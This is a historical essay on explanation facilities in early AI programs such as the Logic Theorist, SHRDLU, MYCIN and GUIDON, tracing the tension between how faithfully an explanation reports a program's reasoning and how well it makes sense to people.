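# Explanation in Early AI: Accuracy About the Program's Reasoning Versus Sense to People

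## What did early AI researchers count as an explanation?

An explanation facility is the part of a computer program that explains to a person how the program reached its answer. Artificial intelligence researchers began to build these facilities in earnest in the 1970s, mostly for expert systems, which give advice in a narrow field, such as infectious disease, using knowledge collected from human specialists. The user was often a professional who would be responsible for the consequences of the advice, and the builders wanted that person to be able to check it. It was less clear what made an explanation good. Builders mostly asked whether it correctly reported what the program had done, while people in ordinary life mostly ask whether an explanation makes sense to them. The same explanation can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

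### A clogged fuel filter

In *Explaining reasoning*, a survey of explanation in these systems, Southwick (1991) imagines a program that diagnoses car faults. The driver reports that the engine spluttered, and the program concludes that a clogged fuel filter made it die. If the driver asks why, the program can print that the driver mentioned spluttering and that, by one of its rules, a coughing engine may mean a faulty filter. If all the program did was match a symptom to the condition of a stored rule and draw the rule's conclusion, this report is complete and correct. But a driver who has never heard of a fuel filter learns only that somebody once thought a coughing engine and a faulty filter were connected.

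The program could instead print that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine stops. A mechanic would say much the same, and most drivers can follow it. Southwick gives this sentence as the output of a more elaborate program with a causal model of the car, and for that program it would be accurate. The simpler program has no representation of petrol or its flow. A programmer would have had to write the sentence beforehand and attach it to the rule, so a driver who took it for a record of the program's reasoning would be mistaken.

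Three terms distinguish these accounts. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reports the steps and knowledge the system used. Intelligibility is how well the explanation makes sense to a listener, given what they already know. A justification is a reason why a step is sound given how the subject itself works, here cars, whether or not the program used that reason. The rule printed by the simple program has fidelity but doesn't justify the step, whereas the sentence about petrol justifies it with a reason the program didn't use.

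Intelligibility and justification are different properties, though the petrol sentence has both. A page on the chemistry of combustion would justify the diagnosis at least as well, but most drivers wouldn't understand it. The remark that old engines get tired might satisfy a driver, but it justifies nothing. Intelligibility also depends on the audience. An experienced mechanic finds the bare rule perfectly clear because the mechanic can fill in the part about the petrol and the carburettor.

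Researchers eventually listed these demands separately. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed nine, starting with fidelity. For fidelity, they wanted the program to compose its text directly from the knowledge it used to solve the problem. They ruled out sentences written in advance, because programmers keep changing a program and nobody can guarantee that the old sentences still describe it. A program can fully meet the fidelity requirement without meeting either of two others on the list, naturalness (presenting the explanation coherently) and sensitivity (adjusting it to the user's knowledge and goals).

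The car example also illustrates most of the components that early systems used. The statement about coughing engines is a production rule, an if-then statement that a program applies when its conditions are met. It is also a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually helps to solve a problem but can fail, since engines cough for other reasons too. A stored record of the steps the program takes in one run is called a trace, and an explanation facility designed for fidelity usually starts from it.

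### Programs as explanations of people

Traces are older than expert systems, and their first users wanted them for a different purpose, to explain human behaviour. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) treated the program itself as the explanation. They wrote that to explain something a person does is to supply "a program of primitive information processes that generates this behavior." Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. Given the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, it proved 38.

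The Logic Theorist used heuristics to prove theorems. It worked backward from the expression it had to prove and tried substitutions only in the known theorems that resembled the expression in certain ways, about one in ten. It was not guaranteed to find a proof, and it stopped after a while if it hadn't found one. Newell and colleagues had also devised an exhaustive search of all possibilities, but that would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

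The experimenters could have the machine print every subproblem it took up and every method it tried, including the failures. They illustrate this with the theorem "p implies p". The program first looks for a similar theorem in which to substitute, and finds none. Then it looks for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", so that it would only need to prove A. It finds one, but A is p, which is not true in general and so has no proof. Later it tries to build a chain. It already has the theorem "p implies (p or p)", so it only needs "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom. The finished proof joins these two known statements by a rule of inference, while the trace is much longer and consists mostly of failed attempts.

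The short proof justifies the theorem to someone who doubts it, but a psychologist wants to see the dead ends. Newell and colleagues compared the program's printout to the words of a person thinking aloud while solving a problem. They noted that an investigator can establish exactly how the printed lines correspond to the machine's internal processes, but has to infer a human subject's processes from what the subject says. They also noticed that how much trial and error the program seems to use depends on how much of the record it prints. A printout can therefore be correct in every line but leave out enough to make the program look more insightful than it was.

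In 1958 the comparison with people was still loose. Newell, Shaw and Simon had built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, had not fitted it to human data, and expected many of its details to match nothing in human thought. Newell and Simon made a much closer comparison with their next program, the General Problem Solver, which looked for a difference between the expression it had and the expression it wanted, then for a rule that would reduce the difference. They compared its trace with the transcript of a student who talked aloud while working on the same logic problem, and counted any mismatch against the program. They wanted the program to match human thought, whereas an expert system's user would later want an explanation that matched the program. The trace was also meant for scientists, who had good reason to put up with tedium. Still, if a program takes the steps a person would take,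 a person ought to be able to recognise an accurate report of them, though how far this holds depends on how closely the program's steps resemble a person's.

### SHRDLU's reasons

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at the start of the 1970s, could answer questions in English about its own actions. A person typed commands and questions, and the program controlled a simulated robot arm that moved toy blocks and pyramids around a table on a screen. In the abstract of *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), Winograd wrote that the program had "a simple model of its own mentality."

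*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a long sample dialogue in which the user asks when the program picked up the green pyramid. The program replies that it did so while stacking up three blocks. When the user asks "why?", it answers "to get rid of it." Asked why again, it says it was to clean off the red cube. It cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green one, and did that to build the stack. When the user asks why once more, it answers "because you asked me to."

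SHRDLU carried out a command by setting up a goal and breaking it into smaller and smaller goals. To grasp one block while holding another, it had to get rid of the block in its hand, which meant putting it on the table, which meant finding an empty spot and moving the hand there. SHRDLU kept selected parts of this structure after the action was over. To answer a "why" question, it looked up the goal that had called the action and put that goal into English, so each further "why" moved up one level. To answer a "how" question, it listed the goals directly below. It was also hard to trick into inventing a reason. When the user asked why it had dropped a certain block, the program found no such event in its record and answered that it could not explain something that had not happened.

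These answers have fidelity because they give the goals that actually moved the arm. They are also easy to understand, partly because Winograd designed the program to replace its internal label for a block with a phrase about size, colour and shape, and to use pronouns. When the user asked whether a certain block was supported, the program replied that it was, by the table, because Winograd had built in some heuristics about what a person asking a question would want to know. But I suspect good phrasing would not have helped if the goals had been strange. Everybody who has handled objects knows why you clear the top of a block before lifting it, so in a world of toy blocks, an accurate account of the program's steps was very nearly the account a person would have given.

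SHRDLU's explanations fell short when the user wanted a reason that lay outside its goals. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answered "I don't know." The scene contained no example, and the program could not examine the procedures that determined what it could do. The user then told it to stack up two pyramids. It tried, failed, and printed "I can't," without mentioning the pointed top, which a child would have given as the reason.

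People in conversation keep a model of what the other person knows and is trying to find out. Winograd also acknowledged that SHRDLU had only a very primitive one, which it built from what the user had already typed.

### Programs that did not explain

Programs for working specialists explained less than the toy robot did. *History*, a draft chapter by Simon Brooke on explanation in expert systems, points out that two famous early ones, Internist for medical diagnosis and Macsyma for symbolic mathematics, had nothing resembling an explanation facility, and that their builders claimed none. DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer readings, had a function called EXPLAIN. At the end of a run it printed some internal variables, including a "goodlist" of chemical groups that the molecule might contain and a "badlist" of groups that the data excluded.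 The printout was accurate, and a chemist who knew the program could have reconstructed a justification from it, but anyone else would have struggled. Users could not question the program while it ran, and Brooke found no sign that its builders had added a proper explanation facility by 1978.

### Gorry's two demands

G. Anthony Gorry, a researcher at MIT, had built a medical program with the same problem. It stored probabilities linking symptoms to diseases and figures for the cost and risk of each test and treatment, and at every stage it calculated whether another test was worthwhile. On acute kidney failure, it agreed with expert specialists in over 90 percent of the test cases. In a sample session on congenital heart disease, the user asks for the three most likely diagnoses and receives "2 with probability .68", followed by diseases 18 and 24. This output exactly matches the state of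 the program's calculation, but the user then asks for the name of disease 4, gets it, and has to type that they meant disease 24.

Gorry (1973), in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making*, argued that formal decision models of this kind were too limited for complex clinical problems. He had already made this argument in a June 1972 working paper, *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project*. There he wrote that the tests had been strongly biased in the program's favour, and that the program used a different method from the experts whose performance it matched. Kidney specialists did little exhaustive searching. They used many rules, held with varying degrees of certainty, each naming a diagnosis worth trying first when one finding was present and another was missing. Gorry had begun a new program that would accept statements of roughly this form directly from physicians.

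Such a program would need to explain itself so that experts could correct it. Over months of work with two specialists, Gorry had noticed that they could state only part of their knowledge in advance, and that much of the rest came out when he or the program got something wrong. An expert has to see where the program went wrong to correct it, so Gorry required that it identify "the steps in a deduction and the facts employed." This is a practical demand for fidelity, since an expert who saw a misreported step would try to fix the wrong rule. In the same passage, he required that the explanation "be in terms the physicians can understand." Gorry had set out both standards by the middle of 1972, and he gave no hint that they might conflict.

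Gorry had some reason to expect that a correct report of the new program's steps would be in terms physicians understood. Its rules would come from physicians and would use the concepts in which they organise what they know, such as kidney function and whether it is stable or changing. Gorry also asked how much common sense these concepts presuppose, meaning the everyday knowledge that John McCarthy had wanted programs to reason with since his Advice Taker proposal of the late 1950s. He thought the precise language of medicine might make most of it unnecessary. A program could contain many facts about streptococcal infection without any concept of germs, and a physician would have little need to ask it about germs. The argument is reasonable for physicians who know the field, but it does not apply to listeners who cannot fill in what the program lacks.

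Researchers at Stanford read Gorry's essay while they were developing MYCIN, an expert system for infections that later became known for its WHY and HOW commands. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984), Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe called the essay a landmark. They could no longer recall exactly when their group first had the idea that a program should make its reasoning visible, and they warned against assuming that explanation had been a primary aim from the start. When Gorry's essay appeared, MYCIN had only one command for showing its reasoning, which displayed the rule the program was considering, and they conceded that this did not count as an explanation by Gorry's criteria.

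## How did MYCIN explain itself, and why did accuracy come first?

MYCIN at first had one command, RULE, which Edward Shortliffe had added to help with debugging. Each question MYCIN asked came from a rule it was considering, and RULE printed that rule in LISP, the team's programming language. Buchanan and Shortliffe recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that the group realised at its weekly meetings that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician. They attached English phrases to the parts that made up the rules, and by 1973 a physician could type RULE and read the same rule in English.

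Randall Davis then joined the project. He changed the RULE command to WHY, let the user repeat it to follow the reasoning further, and added a second command, HOW. Both became part of TEIRESIAS, the program he wrote for his doctorate to explain MYCIN and help experts correct it. *Explanation* (Davis, 1980) describes TEIRESIAS in detail. In a *Foreword* to a book about the project, Newell called MYCIN "the granddaddy of expert systems". Other researchers were still writing about how to build WHY and HOW in 1982.

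### Working backward from a goal

MYCIN advised physicians on bacterial infections, at first mainly infections of the blood. A laboratory needs a day or two, and sometimes longer, to identify the bacteria in a specimen, and the physician often has to choose a drug before then. MYCIN asked about the patient and the specimen, inferred which organisms were likely, and recommended treatment. In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) wrote that perhaps their main reason for choosing symbolic rules over a purely statistical method was to avoid a "black box". This account may oversimplify the history, since Buchanan and Shortliffe were later vague about when the idea arose.

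MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the specialists, like Gorry's, could not simply state everything they knew. But they could supply individual facts when the team discussed difficult patients with them and asked them to justify each decision. They could also read and criticise those facts once the team had written them as rules.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means working backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. If it was still unknown whether a condition held, finding out became a new goal, and MYCIN looked up the rules for that goal in the same way. When the rules couldn't settle a goal, it prompted the physician for the answer. It requested laboratory results before trying any rules, since the physician probably had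 them at hand. These goals and subgoals form a goal tree, which is an "and/or" tree because all the conditions of a rule normally have to hold, while any of several rules may support the same goal.

MYCIN also set its goals broadly. If a rule required the organism to be *E. coli*, the program tried to determine the organism's identity rather than check only for *E. coli*. It then tried every relevant rule unless one of them identified the organism with certainty. This occasionally wasted effort, but it kept questions on one topic together, and the team thought a methodical consultation was worth the extra work.

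### A question about a hospital infection

In one consultation the team published, the physician is consulting MYCIN about an unidentified organism from a patient's blood, labeled ORGANISM-1. At question 15, MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. If the physician types WHY, the program first restates the query in full, as a question about why it is important to determine whether the infection was acquired there. It then answers that the information will help to find the category of the organism, and prints Rule 037.

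The program lists three of the rule's conditions as already established: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped, and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It still has to establish the fourth, that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The program adds that the same rule gives weak evidence (.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

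The physician can type WHY again to ask why the category matters. MYCIN responds that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity, and prints Rule 003, which connects the two. Each WHY moves up the goal tree, while HOW moves down it to show the ways the program has established a condition or might still do so. When the physician types HOW and the number of the gram stain condition, the program prints "You said so" and cites question 11.

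SHRDLU had also answered "why" by moving up to a higher goal, but it didn't need to explain how its goals were connected because they were so familiar. A physician might well doubt that a hospital stay has much to do with an organism's category, so MYCIN printed the rule that connected them.

To answer these questions, the program had to keep a record of the consultation. Scott, Clancey and colleagues call this record the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node holds a goal and the ways the program tried to reach it, whether by asking a numbered question or by trying rules. For each rule, the program recorded whether it had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. When checking a rule created a subgoal, the program attached the subgoal's node below the rule's node. To answer WHY and HOW, the program only had to follow these connections.

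The program also had to read its own rules. The team wrote all the rules from about 60 basic functions and gave each function a template that described its parts. The template for CONCLUDE, for example, had places for the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the rule's conditions and the strength of its conclusion. The program used the templates to translate rules into English and to identify which conditions it had already checked. When an expert added a rule made from the same functions, MYCIN could explain it without anyone writing a sentence for it. People had written the phrases in the templates beforehand, but the program put them together using the rule it was about to run. This is close to what Moore and Paris later required for fidelity.

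The history tree also let MYCIN explain what it had not done. After a consultation, a physician could ask in ordinary English why it had ruled out streptococcus. The program then searched for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and reported why they had failed, for instance because one required a round organism and this one was a rod. MYCIN interpreted such questions using about 50 word patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words, which was enough for the narrow vocabulary of infectious disease.

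### Evidence for and against

In the version of this consultation that Davis prints, the physician also asks how MYCIN established that the organism was facultative. The program replies that Rule 027 gave evidence of .8 that it was, and Rule 033 gave evidence of .2 that it was not. This left a total of .6, so the program accepted the condition.

These numbers are certainty factors, which run from -1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The team introduced them because their experts kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". MYCIN collected the evidence for a conclusion in one total, MB, and the evidence against it in another, MD, and subtracted:

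CF = MB − MD = .8 − .2 = .6

MYCIN generally treated a condition as true if its certainty factor was above .2, so .6 was enough. It then multiplied the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions by the strength of the rule to get the strength of the evidence for the conclusion. If the other conditions of Rule 037 are certain, the evidence for Enterobacteriaceae in this patient is .6 × .8, or .48. The WHY display shows .8, which is how strong the conclusion would be if every condition were certain. The display reports the rule correctly, but a physician would have to know the arithmetic to work out what the rule contributes in this case.

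MYCIN subtracted only evidence against the same conclusion. Scott and colleagues print a slightly different answer to the question about oxygen, in which the .2 supports a competing value, anaerobic, meaning that the organism grows without oxygen. In that answer, the program keeps the two figures separate, .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic, and accepts the stronger.

The formula changed in about 1977. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that under the old formula, a single contrary rule could cancel the support of many others. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the evidence for a conclusion to .999. One opposing rule with a strength of .8 would then reduce it to .199, just below the threshold, and MYCIN would ignore the conclusion. William van Melle's new formula divided the difference by 1 − min(MB, MD), which raises the result in this example to about .99. For the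 facultative organism, the result is .6 divided by .8, or .75.

A physician who asked the same HOW question before and after this change could therefore have received .6 and .75 for the same evidence. Both answers would have reported the program's calculation accurately without explaining why anybody should combine evidence that way. Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, had pressed the team early on to say whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. They replied that they were doing neither. They wanted a program that made good decisions and that experts and practising physicians could understand.

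A certainty factor could also combine how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to miss. *Pseudomonas* is aggressive and resists most common antibiotics, so the team raised its weight in a rule about burned patients to make sure that MYCIN considered it when choosing treatment. A physician who read the rule would see one number and could not tell how much of it reflected likelihood and how much reflected danger. The numbers had formal problems too. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that their original definition was inconsistent with the functions that MYCIN used to combine them. Heckerman and Shortliffe later argued, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors and have a firm basis in probability theory.

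### Skipping the obvious steps

An accurate record contains many steps that nobody needs to hear. One MYCIN rule classifies an organism as a gram-positive rod if it is gram-positive and a rod. The program needed that step, but a physician learns nothing from it.

Davis estimated the information in a rule as −log CF, where CF is the rule's certainty factor, using what he called a very rough analogy with information theory. A rule that is true by definition has a CF of 1, so its information is zero. The weaker the rule, the more information it has. With natural logarithms, a rule of strength .9 scores about .11 and a rule of strength .2 scores about 1.6. The program added up the scores from the current question to the top of the goal tree, scaled the total to 10, and let the user choose how far to move.

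In Davis's example, MYCIN has asked whether the organism was present in significant numbers. Three WHYs would show that the answer helps to decide whether there is significant disease, that this helps to locate the infection, and that the location helps to decide which organisms the treatment should cover. The three rules have strengths of .9, 1.0 and .9, and together make up about two-fifths of the distance to the top. If the physician types "WHY 4" instead, the program replies in one sentence that it is asking about the numbers to determine what the treatment should cover. If this is too brief, the command EXPLAIN gives the same reasoning in smaller steps.

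The measure works well for definitions, but otherwise I find it hard to defend as a guide to what a person would learn. A weak association that a specialist has known for years scores higher than a strong one that a student has never seen. Davis acknowledged that the measure ignored the user's knowledge and had no formal basis, because certainty factors are not probabilities. He valued it as a "dial" for making explanations more or less detailed. It at least shortened explanations without making them false. The program left out intermediate steps but did not replace them with others, and the user could always bring them back.

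### When a recap is enough

This approach assumes, as Davis stated openly, that a recap of a program's actions can explain them if it has the right level of detail. He used a chess program as an example. Reporting that the program "picked the best choice" is too general because it omits how the program chose the move, while describing the movement of data between the computer's registers is too detailed to show the reasoning about chess. The recap also has to be complete enough to account for what the program did. For MYCIN, Davis treated the use of one rule as the smallest step worth reporting.

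Davis also assumed that the observer has some framework for making sense of the program's actions. In MYCIN this was the goal tree, but other programs might not have such a framework. Davis imagined a physician interrupting a diagnostic program while it was calculating probabilities by Bayes' theorem, and he could not think of an explanation that would help, at any level of detail. He added that a recap of the arithmetic for a complicated electrical circuit would teach very little physics.

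Davis had several reasons to think that MYCIN met both conditions. Diagnosis involves a good deal of deduction, and everybody is familiar with inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Most importantly, the rules came from medical experts, so Davis expected them to reflect accepted patterns of reasoning, in pieces of a size that a physician could follow. He admitted that he had not tried to prove this formally, and he meant that the explanations were comprehensible and complete for people who worked in medicine, not for everybody.

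This argument required only that MYCIN and the expert use similar knowledge and reach similar answers. Scott and colleagues wrote that such a system "need not be a psychological model, imitating a human's reasoning process." Newell and Simon had wanted a program's trace to match human thought step by step, and the MYCIN team gave up that aim. But they still needed physicians to find the trace familiar, and they relied on the rules to make it so. Where MYCIN did something that was not in the rules, or where a rule contained a programmer's device, there was no particular reason to expect a physician to recognise it.

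### Accuracy first

Davis ranked three criteria for the explanation facility by importance. The first was accuracy, which meant that explanations had to give a true picture of what was going on in the program. The second was comprehensibility, which meant brevity and suitable vocabulary for users who were not programmers. The third was human engineering, by which Davis meant ease of use, power and speed.

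Davis acknowledged that accuracy and comprehensibility could conflict. The team was tempted to "dress things up just a bit" and hide the less impressive or less transparent parts of MYCIN's behaviour. This was mainly because they wanted the explanations to be comprehensible, and some of the program's decisions had computational reasons that were awkward to justify in layman's terms. Davis's rule was that when two criteria conflicted, the higher-ranked one took priority, so an explanation had to be accurate first and then as comprehensible as accuracy allowed.

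Physicians had complained that MYCIN did not ask its opening questions in the order they were used to. They expected to discuss a culture's site, timing and method of collection as soon as anyone mentioned it. The team therefore gave each kind of object, such as a culture, a list of standard questions, which the program asked as soon as the object came up. This made the consultation more natural, but no rule had prompted these questions, so MYCIN had no higher goal to report if a physician typed WHY.

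Davis wrote a special response instead of having the program print some plausible rule that used the answer. When a user asks why the site of a culture is needed, MYCIN replies that there are two standard attributes to determine in discussing a culture and that the site is one of them. It adds that the site is very important for identifying organisms and significant for detecting contamination. It chooses between phrases such as "very important" and "significant" by counting the rules that use the information. The response is accurate and fairly clear, but Davis warned that users who probed the early part of a consultation could still come across perplexing operations, and that explaining the reasons for them to a nonprogrammer would take a long discussion.

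### Finding a missing rule

Davis put accuracy first for the sake of debugging, which he demonstrated with a consultation about a patient called Albert Hall. MYCIN concludes that the organism may be *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. An expert replies that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other organisms are missing. TEIRESIAS then displays the rule that produced the unwanted conclusion. One of the rule's conditions is that the organism's category is not known.

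The expert types HOW to find out why MYCIN did not know the category. The program answers that no rule deduced it and names two that failed. One required the patient to have acquired the infection in hospital, which he had not. The other was for meningitis in very young infants. The expert concludes that there should be a rule for a case like this and begins to type it in. Davis had created the fault by removing a rule before the session. All four conditions of Rule 037 hold for Albert Hall, so a rule like it would have supplied the category.

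Gorry had wanted accurate steps for this purpose. If MYCIN had presented a more reasonable-looking argument for *Pseudomonas*, the expert would have had no reason to look for the missing rule. The program showed the list of failed rules only during debugging, because Davis thought it would not normally be useful to other users. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977), Scott, Clancey and colleagues likewise recommended using explanations to check that additions to a developing system worked correctly.

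Explanation had purposes besides debugging. The team thought that physicians would reject a program that printed orders without reasons, and a later survey of physicians supported this intuition. Buchanan and Shortliffe eventually listed understanding, education, acceptance and persuasion alongside debugging. Accuracy matters for these too, since a physician deciding whether to trust advice needs to know its actual basis. But persuasion can also tempt a builder to polish the argument, and an explanation can be accurate without educating anybody. Accuracy was plainly indispensable for debugging, and the builders could check for themselves whether the explanations worked for that purpose. Davis and colleagues reported that the facility had passed "the most fundamental test", because it had become easier to ask the system what it had done than to trace the code by hand. This test measures the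 benefit to programmers, since physicians had never had the option of tracing the code.

### What MYCIN could not explain

Davis also described where the facility failed, and some of these failures were of accuracy. MYCIN chose drugs partly by a calculation meant to cover all the likely organisms with as few drugs and side effects as possible. Much of this calculation was in LISP code rather than rules, so TEIRESIAS could not explain it. A physician could examine the diagnosis in detail but not the reasons for choosing one combination of drugs over another, although treatment was the point of the consultation. William Clancey later rewrote this part of the program so that an algorithm proposed treatments, rules evaluated them, and the program could explain both steps.

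The rules could also hide their authors' intentions. Some experts and programmers ordered a rule's conditions so that MYCIN would investigate one thing before another, but the program had no record of which rules they had written this way. An explanation would print the conditions correctly without giving the reason for their order. Davis found that when his explanations were cryptic, this sort of gap was often the cause.

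Other questions fell outside the goal tree. A physician who typed WHY might have wanted to know why MYCIN had asked this question instead of another, or why it had asked now. The program always restated WHY in the one sense it could answer. Davis suggested that a more general facility might separate explanation from control flow, as people do when they describe a solution differently from how they found it.

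Davis's most revealing example, like the one with Rule 037, starts with a question about whether a patient acquired an infection in hospital. Typing WHY produces a different rule, which gives weak evidence (.2) that a gram-negative, facultative rod from a hospital infection is *Pseudomonas*. A newcomer might then ask why such an organism is likely to be *Pseudomonas*. The answer is that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals, but MYCIN had no representation of this fact. Davis recognised that a user could go on to ask why those bacteria are common there, and that a program has to stop answering such questions somewhere. But he had wanted students to find the explanations educational, and MYCIN could not answer even the first of these questions except by showing the rule again.

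## Why did accurate explanations fail to make sense to people?

William Clancey found out how much MYCIN's explanations left out when he tried to teach medical students with them. He had joined the project in January 1975, and he and Buchanan soon chose a tutoring program as his thesis project. The plan seemed sound because the rules came from specialists, the team had wanted the explanations to be educational, and by 1979 two formal evaluations had rated MYCIN's choice of drugs as comparable to that of the infectious disease faculty at Stanford's medical school. Clancey expected mostly to reuse the existing explanation facility. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes his surprise at how little it helped students.

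### Teaching with MYCIN's rules

The tutoring program, GUIDON, was working by early 1979. As Clancey explains in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, the student acts as a consultant. GUIDON describes a patient, and the student asks for more facts and suggests which organisms may be responsible. MYCIN has already solved the case, so GUIDON can compare the student's questions and guesses with the rules that MYCIN applied. There were about 450 medical rules, and another 200 rules determined how GUIDON taught, including when to ask the student a question and which medical rule to discuss next.

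In one session, the patient has severe burns and suspected meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The student asks how the burns are relevant. GUIDON replies that MYCIN will use them to conclude that *Pseudomonas* might be present, and cites Rule 578. The student learns that burns and *Pseudomonas* are connected, but not why.

Clancey had foreseen this and stored a specialist's note beside the rule. According to the note, a severe burn is sterile only very briefly, and gram-negative bacteria dominate it by the third day and have invaded tissue well below the surface by the fifth. The note justifies the rule, but MYCIN did not use the note in its reasoning. Moore and Paris also later ruled out this kind of prewritten text.

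Notes on single rules could not solve a second problem. Clancey (1986) illustrates it in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* with an exchange that he considered pivotal. A student suggests *Neisseria meningitidis* for a 34-year-old patient and gives the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replies that the age is not evidence for this conclusion.

MYCIN nevertheless had a rule that connected the two. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis* (Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan, 1979) gives the text of Rule 507. If the infection is meningitis, the stained culture shows no organisms, the infection is bacterial, the patient has no head injury defect, and the patient is between 15 and 55, then there is evidence of .74 for *Neisseria*. The student's reason was good. But MYCIN had not yet settled all the other conditions, so it had concluded nothing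 about organisms, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave.

GUIDON's reply accurately described the state of MYCIN's reasoning but was medically wrong. The student had thought of a likely organism after hearing a few facts, but MYCIN evaluated organisms only after working down from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis. MYCIN also had no record of which condition in Rule 507 was the evidence for *Neisseria* and which only described the situation where that evidence counted.

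### The tetracycline rule

Clancey encountered a simpler version of the problem in his first months on the project. In April 1975, as Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he wrote an essay about why one of MYCIN's shortest rules was so hard to understand. The rule was that the program should not prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient less than 8 years old. Clancey knew what all the words meant, but he could not see why the rule was correct.

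*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, explains why physicians avoid giving tetracycline to young children. The drug binds chemically to growing bone, a process called chelation. This discolours the teeth, and the permanent teeth can end up black. People consider that an undesirable change to the body, so physicians avoid the drug. MYCIN's rule contained only the child's age and the decision about the drug. If a physician asked about the decision, the program could print the rule exactly, but the rule did not mention the damage to teeth that justified it.

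Knowing the missing steps also helps people handle cases that don't fit a rule. A physician who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline exists to prevent discoloured teeth can break it when no other drug is available, because the infection might kill the child. MYCIN could not do this. Clancey also describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism that people normally encountered by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had not been there, but freak winds had carried the organism to them. The cases broke the rule about travel, yet a person who knew how the infection spreads could still make sense of them.

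How much of the chain an explanation should contain is less obvious. An explainer could add which molecules take part in chelation and under what conditions, and would soon need the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied well before that, when they hear about the teeth, and don't ask why black teeth are unwelcome. Clancey observed that listeners rest on "islands of familiarity". Most of MYCIN's rules against particular antibiotics depend on some unwelcome effect, such as nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. Once listeners recognise the effect as unwelcome, the rule makes sense to them, even if they don't know how the drug produces it.

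Davis chose the single rule as the smallest step worth reporting because MYCIN reasoned one rule at a time. In Clancey's account, the right step size depends on what the listener already knows, so the program's own steps may be too large or too small.

### What experts skip

Clancey doubted that the specialists had simply left some of their reasoning out of the rules they gave MYCIN, or that better interviews would recover it. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, many could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken.

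Tetracycline affects growing teeth in the same way in every young patient, so a physician gains nothing by working through the process each time, and it is quicker to go directly from the child's age to the decision. A rule that links only the age and the decision may therefore describe an expert's thinking on an ordinary case quite well.

This explains how Davis could be right about experts even though GUIDON failed with students. He expected people who worked in medicine to recognise MYCIN's reasoning because it came from people like them. A specialist who reads the tetracycline rule either knows that the drug can stain children's teeth or has learned to use the rule without knowing the reason for it. A student has neither advantage. Even a more accurate report of the program's reasoning, or of the specialist's, would leave out steps the student needs, because neither the program nor the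 specialist took them.

The evidence for this is Clancey's experience of interviewing physicians, not an experiment. Clancey allowed that physicians who answered hesitantly might have forgotten the reasons or never known them. His conclusion does not depend on which is true, as long as physicians do not use the reasons when they treat an ordinary patient.

An obvious remedy was to write the missing steps as new rules, so that MYCIN would reason through them and an accurate account of its reasoning would include them. Clancey considered this for the rules about meningitis, where the missing steps describe how an organism enters the body and reaches the brain. But a physician usually cannot observe these steps, and more often identifies the organism first and works out its route afterwards. A program that tried to establish the route first would spend its time on questions that nobody could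 answer.

Physicians do use the causal story at other times. *Streptococcus viridans* normally lives in the mouth, so a physician who finds it in the heart will wonder how it got there and may ask about recent dental work. Physicians also use the story to check that a finished diagnosis accounts for everything. Clancey concluded that students need a causal model to understand new associations, but will be slow at diagnosis if they always reason through it. A set of rules designed for efficient diagnosis may therefore be a poor source of explanations, and adding explanations to the rules could make the diagnosis worse.

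### Four kinds of reason

Not every rule needs a causal story. Clancey found four kinds of justification behind MYCIN's rules.

| Kind of rule | Example | Why it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may belong to the genus *Bacteroides* (.6) | Organisms of this genus have these properties |
| Cause | A patient with bacterial meningitis who takes steroids may have an *E. coli* infection (.4) | Steroids weaken the body's defences |
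| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Everybody knows this |
| Domain fact | A drug taken by mouth and poorly absorbed was not given adequately | An adequate dose, by definition, reaches a high enough level in the body |

Stating the property, fact or definition is usually enough to explain identification rules, world facts and domain facts. Causal rules need more explanation because they depend on a process they do not mention.

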